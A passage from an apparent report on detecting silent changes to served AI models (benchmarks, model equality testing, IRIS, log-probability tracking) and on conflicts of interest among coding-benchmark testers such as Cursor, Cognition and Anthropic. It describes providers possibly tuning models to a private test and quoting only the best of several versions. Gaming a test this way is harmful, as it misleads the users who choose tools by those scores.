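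A suite of stored tasks makes this kind of retest routine: the developer records a model's score, runs the same tasks again later and compares the scores. The method is easy to understand and measures something the developer cares about, but it misses small changes. Suppose a public tracker runs the same 50 tasks once a day. With pass rates near 50%, chance gives each day's score a standard error of about 7 points. Pooling a week of runs reduces this to 2.7 points, but then a drop takes days to show up. If the tracker raises an alarm whenever a day's score falls outside its 95% range, an unchanged model will set it off about 18 times a year.

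Benchmark scores are particularly bad at revealing lower numerical precision, the money-saving change that users often suspect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared openly available models with versions that stored their weights in 8 bits. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Test | Original | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8% | 62.3% |
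| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH (competition problems) | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.6% | 33.2% |

The smaller model lost 5 points in mathematics, but most differences were small, and the larger model did better on science at lower precision. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of every token, but a benchmark score depends only on whether the final answers are right, so most of these changes don't affect it. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a tester using a separate set of questions for each version would need about 170,000 questions per version to detect the half-point drop in the first row, but MMLU has only about 14,000.

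Cai and colleagues add that rate limits and budgets keep outsiders from repeating a benchmark many times. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known questions and send only those to the full model. A private suite is less exposed to this because its questions aren't publicly listed. All these tests used short questions, so they don't show how lower precision affects a coding task with hundreds of steps.

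Comparing results task by task, as in a paired test, can reveal changes that cancel out in the total. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes from barely noticeable to drastic. They asked 100 algebra questions ten times each and compared the accuracy on each question. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the altered one would show the larger difference 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

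### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Other methods test whether two servers give the same range of answers, regardless of whether those answers are right. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced one such method, model equality testing, in 2024. It needs a trusted copy of the model, such as an open model run on the tester's own machine.

As Cai and colleagues describe it, the tester sends the same 25 prompts to the provider and to the trusted copy many times and keeps the first 50 tokens of each answer. To compare two answers, the tester counts the positions where they have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" agree in two positions out of three. The tester then calculates:

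**distance = average agreement within the provider's answers + average agreement within the copy's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two sets**

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal, so the distance is close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 11 positions, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To judge whether 4 is large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the servers differ.

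Cai and colleagues found that this test works poorly when only some of the answers come from a substitute model. When an 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. The test can also raise an alarm when an honest provider runs the same weights on different software. That is a false alarm for a tester looking for fraud, but useful for one who wants to know whether two servers are interchangeable.

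Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider would find harder to spot. The tester sends ordinary user prompts to the provider, once each, and collects many answers to every prompt from the trusted copy. The copy then scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each chosen token was. For each prompt, the tester works out where the provider's answer ranks:

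**rank = (copy's answers with a lower score + random fraction × copy's answers with an equal score) ÷ total number of the copy's answers**

The random fraction, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the provider's answer scores higher than 37 of the copy's 50 answers and ties with none, its rank is 0.74. Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the provider's model often produces tokens that are unlikely under the copy. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven the ranks are. Zhu and colleagues found that this method detected substitutes more often than model equality testing did with the same number of calls to the provider.

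### How many queries IRIS needs

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe IRIS, a method that needs only the text of the answers and estimates in advance how many queries a check will take. They designed it to check gateways, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. A gateway might send every request to a cheaper model, or only some of them, which is harder to notice.

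With IRIS, a tester asks the served model for random output, such as 16 random ones and zeros. Language models are bad at randomness, and each produces its own patterns, such as favoring certain openings. Before the test, the tester collects answers from a trusted source of the claimed model and from likely substitutes, and trains a small program to tell them apart. An answer that looks unlike the claimed model's usual output counts as a "tell".

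Let ε be the share of requests that the gateway sends to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Each query then has a chance of at least εq of producing a tell. The chance that m queries produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than e^(−εqm). To keep the risk of missing the substitute below δ, the tester needs:

**m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (εq)**

In one test, the claimed model was a 16-bit version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B and the substitute was a 4-bit version. Zhang and colleagues measured a q of 0.42. If the gateway sends 10% of requests to the substitute and the tester accepts a 5% risk of missing it:

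**m = ln(20) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 72 queries**

If the gateway diverted only 5% of requests, the tester would need about 143 queries. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, where every answer from the 4-bit version could be identified as coming from it, about 30 queries would be enough if the gateway diverted 10% of requests.

These figures account for the risk of missing a substitute, but not the risk of wrongly accusing a gateway that serves the advertised model. In a control test with slightly fewer measurements per answer, two 16-bit versions of the model still produced tells about 3% of the time. At that rate, 72 queries to a gateway serving the advertised model would include at least one tell 89% of the time. Counting the tells doesn't help much, since that gateway would produce about two and one serving a substitute would produce about five.

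A tester can instead set a stricter definition of a tell. To keep the false-alarm risk at 5% over 72 queries, no more than about one in 1,440 of the genuine model's answers can count as a tell. Confirming a rate that low takes at least 4,300 answers from the trusted source, in addition to the 72 queries. A stricter definition also usually catches fewer of the substitute's answers, so 72 queries is a best case.

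In a more realistic trial on 17 models, IRIS used 80 queries and a fixed standard for false alarms. It detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of requests went to a substitute model, and it raised a false alarm 1.7% of the time when there was no substitution. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart.

IRIS is useful for catching a dishonest reseller, but it is poorly suited to detecting most of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged. Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude changes in effort level. Asking for random digits also wouldn't reveal that a harness deletes the model's reasoning after a session has been idle for a while.

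### Closed models have no trusted copy

Most coding assistants rely on closed models, whose weights only the provider has. A developer who buys Claude through a reseller can check it against Anthropic's own API, but nobody outside Anthropic has a similarly trusted reference for checking that API. Comparing it with Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud service might reveal a fault that affects only one of them, but not a change that Anthropic makes to all of them.

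Outsiders can still compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones. This can show whether the model has changed since they began recording, but not whether it was ever the model the provider tested and advertised. If they began recording during a faulty launch week, the later repair will show up as a change.

The cheapest such check uses log probabilities, the numbers a model uses to choose its next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they average the results of several requests and compare the averages over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The researchers checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider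 serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes on the 14 endpoints run by the hosting company Fireworks.

However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that did not offer them in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that tiny rounding differences decide which one appears at temperature zero.

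To find prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give different answers, the tester sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Even a slight change to the model will usually make it favor one answer. If a prompt used to produce "A" and "The" equally often, ten identical answers in a row would happen by chance only once in 512 tries, so they suggest that something has changed. Finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. The tester has to be able to set the temperature, which some services may not allow.

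| Method | What the tester needs | Can it check a closed model at its own provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Tasks and a grader | Yes, against earlier scores |
| Model equality testing | Many answers from each side | Only against earlier answers |
| Rank-based test | A copy that reveals its token rankings | No |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted source and likely substitutes | Only against earlier answers |
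| Log probabilities | A service that returns them | Yes, against earlier readings |
| Tied prompts | Control of the temperature | Yes, against earlier answers |

Providers could offer stronger proof by using some recent chips that can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights are loaded. In principle, this could show that a closed model's weights are the same as last month's without revealing them. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed area reduced output by less than 3%. But this method works only if providers adopt it, and a changed system prompt or effort level could still alter the answers unless the statement covers those too.

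### Changed behavior and lost ability

The most sensitive methods can detect a change that no user would notice, such as a move to different chips. They don't show whether the model has become worse. Even a lower test score may mean only that the model behaves in a way the grader wasn't designed to handle.

Researchers argued about this in 2023, after Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran exactly as written had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test included those marks when it ran the program. The code itself might have been just as good, although many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

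The study also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version that it wasn't. So GPT-4 had apparently not lost the ability to tell primes from other numbers, because it didn't have that ability in March. The study's researchers later added numbers that were not prime.

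The change in behavior could still break any product that ran GPT-4's code without removing the marks. A developer needs to know about both kinds of change, but the remedies differ. A new line in the harness's instructions may be enough if a coding model starts asking for permission before each edit, but the developer may need another model if the current one can no longer find bugs it used to find.

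A developer can check whether the model has lost an ability by rerunning the failed tasks with clearer instructions or a higher effort level. If the old pass rate returns, the model still has the ability. Otherwise, the ability may be gone, or the developer may not have found the right instructions.

### A protocol for a small developer

A developer with a modest budget can't detect every change, but can avoid BridgeMind's mistake. The first step is to freeze about 40 tasks from real work, along with their graders, the harness and the test machine's settings. Most should be tasks that the model passes on some runs and fails on others, since tasks it always passes reveal only a large drop. The developer should use trial runs to choose the tasks, then measure the baseline with new runs. Otherwise, the pass rates of tasks chosen because of a lucky or unlucky trial run will move back toward their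 usual levels, which will look like a change in the model.

For the baseline, the developer runs each task ten times, spread over several days and different hours. The developer also runs the tasks on a control, an open model whose weights are stored on a machine the developer owns or rents. Runs of the closed model and the control should alternate, so that a slow network or a faulty test machine affects both.

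For each run, the developer should save:

- the time, the exact model version and the company serving it
- the effort level, the temperature and the full instructions, including any that the harness adds
- the number of tokens, the response time, and any errors or timeouts
- any log entry showing that another model answered
- the full transcript, including which files the model read and edited

Token counts are particularly useful because a lower default effort will usually reduce them, even if the provider doesn't announce the change.

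Before the first check, the developer writes down what size of drop will count as an alarm. Suppose each check runs the 40 tasks five times, for 200 runs, against a baseline of 400. Because the tasks are the same, only the variation between runs matters. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so:

**largest standard error of the change = √(0.25 ÷ 400 + 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.3 points**

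Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 puts the alarm threshold at 8.5 points below the baseline. A real drop of 12 points would set off the alarm about four times in five. A three-point drop, like the one Anthropic found in its own tests after adding word limits to Claude Code, would usually go undetected. Weekly checks of an unchanged model might produce about one false alarm a year, so the developer should repeat the whole check before announcing a change.

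Each check costs $800 at $4 per run, which is about what Claude Opus 5.5 costs at High effort on CursorBench. It is cheaper to test a few tied prompts every day, if the service allows it, and run the full suite once a month or when those answers change, token counts jump or complaints rise sharply.

| Closed model's score | Control's score | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Falls past the threshold | Steady | Repeat the check, then compare the logged settings and transcripts |
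| Falls past the threshold | Also falls | Look for a fault in the test machine, harness or grader |
| Steady | Steady, but token counts or tied prompts have changed for the closed model | Record a change in behavior, without claiming a loss of quality |
| Steady | Falls | Repair the control before relying on the next check |

If the drop appears again when the test is rerun, the developer should publish the results for each task on both dates, so that others can check which tasks both scores cover. The developer should add any new tasks as a separate set with its own baseline and keep running the old ones.

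## Commercial interests of the testers and the providers

Many companies that test models for coding assistants buy from the providers whose models they grade, and some also sell competing models. These interests can affect a comparison even if nobody falsifies a score, because the tester chooses what to test and what to publish. For example, a developer who finds that a provider has weakened a model may be hoping for early access to that provider's next one, which is a reason to complain privately instead of publishing the results.

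### Dependence on providers

Providers decide who gets early access. Anthropic says that its early testers' criticism shapes the version of a model it releases, and Paulo Arruda of Shopify describes the testers as "partners in development". Giving criticism to the provider in this way probably makes the models better, but it also means that the public mostly hears the praise. Anthropic's article on the Opus 4.6 trial says that some of the feedback was critical, but it doesn't describe any complaints about the model.

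A company that isn't invited to test a model early can't start adapting its harness until release day, when its competitors may already have had weeks. This gives companies a reason to avoid offending the provider, even if the provider never threatens them. The pressure is more likely to affect what a company publishes than how it calculates a score. For example, a company can announce a record result on launch day but delay a disappointing one or keep it internal.

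### Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor was already selling its own model, Composer, well before the company's ownership changed. Composer appears in the same menu as the suppliers' models it competes with, so Cursor has a reason to emphasize whatever Composer does best. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 on quality for the price, since a Claude model scored slightly higher on CursorBench. The figures supported that claim at the time, but a company with a more capable and more expensive model would probably have charted the results differently.

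In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for stock, according to Nusca's *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Anyone at Cursor who exchanged their shares for SpaceX stock would have a personal stake in Grok's success. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

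SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed November 12 as the cutoff date, and said it would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI said that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken under Elon Musk, and Musk's testimony that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Hours later, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

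The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, as Reuters confirms in *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). The agreement covers the GPT-6 models and adds protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build", though the product keeps its harness, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

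Anthropic called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" after SpaceX had obtained the right to buy Cursor, but before the purchase closed and before OpenAI's notice. Anthropic's article has no date, but it is about Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, and it was online by August 7. Anthropic published another article in the same series on July 15.

The description was generous even without the purchase. Anthropic justifies it by saying that Cursor supports every major model alongside its own. That puts Cursor in a good position to compare models, but it also sells one of them, so it has a reason to prefer a particular result. Anthropic had an interest too, because Cursor had just given its model a record score. In the same article, Nate Schmidt, who maintains Cursor's scores, says that "Fable is the best model for solving our hardest problems". He may well be right, but he also grades the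 models of Anthropic's competitors, which makes it awkward for him to appear in this supplier's advertising.

### A leaderboard without GPT-6

On December 1, the day before the new agreement, Cursor's table for CursorBench 4.1 had no GPT-6 models, probably because OpenAI was withholding new models from Cursor. OpenAI's best entry was the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked 35th of 53 with 40.9%. Cognition, which still had access to new models, had published a FrontierCode score for GPT-6 Astra in October.

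| Model, at its best listed effort level | CursorBench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No score | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 48.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.5% | 26.3% |

In Cursor's table, Grok 4.7 scored 7.7 points higher than OpenAI's best entry, but on FrontierCode, GPT-6 Astra led Grok by 14.2 points. Someone using Cursor's table to choose between OpenAI and SpaceX would therefore get the wrong impression of OpenAI, even if every score in the table were correct.

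Losing a provider also makes it harder to compare models over time, because Cursor can't rerun a model it no longer has access to when it changes the tasks. The first GPT-6 scores since access resumed may be too low, because Cursor normally spends weeks adapting its harness to a new model and may have had much less time with these models.

The company that runs a leaderboard can also create gaps by leaving models out. In Cursor's table for version 4.0, Grok 4.7 trailed Muse Wonder by 4.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 1.4 points. DeepSeek cost about a sixth as much per task as Grok. The table for version 4.1 omits both competitors but still lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 at every effort level. Cursor also dropped its own Composer 2.5 and several older models, so it may have just wanted to save the cost of rerunning them. A short note explaining each omission would help readers judge whether commercial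 interests played a part.

### Launch-day charts and testimonials

A record score is good publicity for the company that measured it. Cursor's *Claude Fable 5*, a forum post announcing that customers could now use the model, led with the model's CursorBench score and its 8-point lead over the previous best. In the replies, one user complained that Fable 5 at low effort took about three minutes and cost $1.72 to fix a tiny bug, and said Composer 2.5 had suited their needs better for about 13 cents. A test that found no difference between two models would have made a much duller announcement, so readers probably see record scores more often than tied results.

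Providers then use the testers' results and comments in their publicity. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 cites Cognition's FrontierCode and a report from Stripe that the model had done months of engineering in days. A later Anthropic article says Fable 5 scored about 30% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model. In the same article, Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, says "we trust no eval" and that his team relies more on its engineers' experience with a model.

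Details can also change when test results become testimonials. Anthropic's article on the Opus 4.6 trial describes one bug at bolt.new that the previous model had repeatedly failed to fix, but later quotes the company's vice president of marketing as saying that Opus 4.6 diagnosed "bugs" of this kind. There may have been other bugs that the article doesn't describe.

Selective quotation can mislead even when every tester is honest. Suppose a provider gives a new model to 30 companies, and the model is exactly as good as the old one. Each company runs both models on 50 of its own tasks. If pass rates are near 50% and the runs are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of:

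**√(0.25 ÷ 50 + 0.25 ÷ 50) = 0.10, or 10 points**

About half of the companies will see an improvement and half a decline, and the average of all 30 results will be close to zero. But the provider quotes only the five best results. With 30 results from a normal distribution, the top five are on average 1.45 standard deviations above the true value, so:

**average of the five quoted results = 0 + 1.45 × 10 = 14.5 points**

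Readers would see five companies independently reporting large gains from a model that is no better than the old one. Even if the new model were 5 points worse, the five quoted results would average a gain of 9.5 points. The apparent gain also depends on how many companies the provider invited. With only ten testers and two equally good models, the best five results would average a gain of about 7 points.

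A model can work better for some testers than for others. It may suit the five quoted companies particularly well, in which case their praise is accurate but a poor guide for everyone else. The wording of the testimonials may not be independent either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the launch testimonials for that model "AI-written", though without giving evidence. If that is true, similar phrases from different companies would be weak evidence that their engineers had noticed the same thing.

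### Providers use Cognition's test

Providers also use private suites before they release a model. The Information reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked Cognition to run its private test, Junior Dev, on their unreleased models. The test consists of problems a junior developer might face, in several programming languages, and focuses on changing existing code. Cognition measures how well the models do and how quickly they finish. Its president, Russell Kaplan, said the company also tells providers about specific weaknesses, such as trouble with long-context questions.

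Both sides gain from this exchange. The provider gets an outside test with tasks unlikely to be in its training data. Cognition, which builds Devin partly on other companies' models, gets models that are better at Devin's kind of work. If a provider responds by improving how its model handles long contexts in general, users of other assistants benefit too.

But a provider can also use feedback to raise its score on Junior Dev, and a model tuned to that test may not improve elsewhere. Cognition has seen the same problem with a public benchmark. Kaplan said that designing Devin to succeed only on SWE-bench did not make it better at real tasks.

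A provider could also send Cognition several versions of a model and quote only the best score. Arena's older chat leaderboard allowed the same kind of selection. Cognition could correct this by testing the chosen version again and publishing only the second score. The Information doesn't report how many versions providers send.

Kaplan also said that the gaps between companies' scores had been narrowing. The models may really have become more alike, or the providers may have tuned them to the test. Cognition could check by keeping a second set of similar tasks on which it never gives providers feedback. If a new model improved much more on Junior Dev than on the second set, tuning would be the likely reason.

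xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which also owns Cursor, so detailed feedback from Cognition on Grok would help a direct competitor of Cognition's own product, Devin.

### What keeps testers honest

A tool maker has a strong commercial reason to choose good models. If Cursor's router sends work to a poor one, users will get worse code and may switch to another assistant. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, says that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. Obvious favoritism toward Grok would therefore damage a reputation that SpaceX paid for. The risk of losing customers is a weaker deterrent to small biases, because hardly any user could tell from their own work that a published score was 3 points too high. SpaceX might also decide that promoting Grok was worth losing some customers.

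Cursor and Cognition have both published results unfavorable to their own models. Composer 2.5 came 73rd of the 81 entries in Cursor's table for version 4.0, and Cognition's SWE-2 came sixth of eight on FrontierCode 2.0. Cursor's figures also no longer supported its earlier claim about Composer's value, because Claude Haiku 5.5 at Low scored 3.2 points higher than Composer for about an eighth of the cost.

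Cursor relies on Anthropic but has still published results unfavorable to Claude. In version 4.1, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at Extra High scored 65.4% for $10.67 per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 at Max scored 61.3% for $48.11. Results like these are more convincing than favorable ones because the company had no commercial reason to want them. They could still contain a smaller bias, since a company can publish a low score for its own model that is a few points too high.

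Competitors can also check each other's results. SpaceX, unlike Cognition, gains if Grok does well, yet both companies' tests put Grok 4.7 well behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is good evidence about Grok, but slightly weaker evidence about Opus, because both companies buy models from Anthropic. There is no similar check on the companies' own models. Cursor's tables for versions 4.0 and 4.1 omit Cognition's SWE-2, and Cognition's comparison of eight models omits Cursor's Composer.

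### Useful safeguards

Publishing the method makes it harder for a company to change the rules to suit a model. Because Cognition explains how blockers work, readers can see why a nearly perfect solution scores zero and decide whether they agree with the rule. But a published method doesn't reveal whether the tasks happen to favor one model, or whether the company left out an inconvenient result.

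Sample tasks help with the first of these problems, as long as the company doesn't pick the most flattering ones. To prevent that, it could publish a numbered list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each task that reveal nothing about its content. An outsider would choose a few numbers at random, and the company would release those tasks and retire them from the suite. Readers could recompute the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered or swapped the tasks.

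The most useful safeguard for launch-day reports and testimonials is to disclose the terms of access. A tester should say when it got the model, whether the provider paid it or gave it free use, and whether the provider could approve the text or restrict what it published. The provider should say how many companies it invited, so that readers who see five quotes from 30 testers can allow for the selection. A tester owned by a provider's competitor should also say whether its supply contract limits published comparisons. This is a practical question for Cursor because the new agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX restricts how SpaceX can use the output of OpenAI's models.

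Outsiders can directly check whether a score is correct only by running the test themselves, and they can't yet do that with CursorBench. Digital Applied notes that the benchmark site BenchLM displays CursorBench scores but leaves them out of its rankings, because Cursor runs the test itself. Cursor could keep its tasks secret and still let an independent evaluator run them under a confidentiality agreement.

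Cost is an obstacle to outside runs. Claude Fable 5.2 at Max costs $48.11 per task, so running it three times on a 100-task suite would cost about $14,400. An evaluator could instead rerun a random sample of tasks on a few models, including the tester's own. That would be enough to reveal a large error. If the tester or a provider pays for the work, the evaluator should also disclose that.
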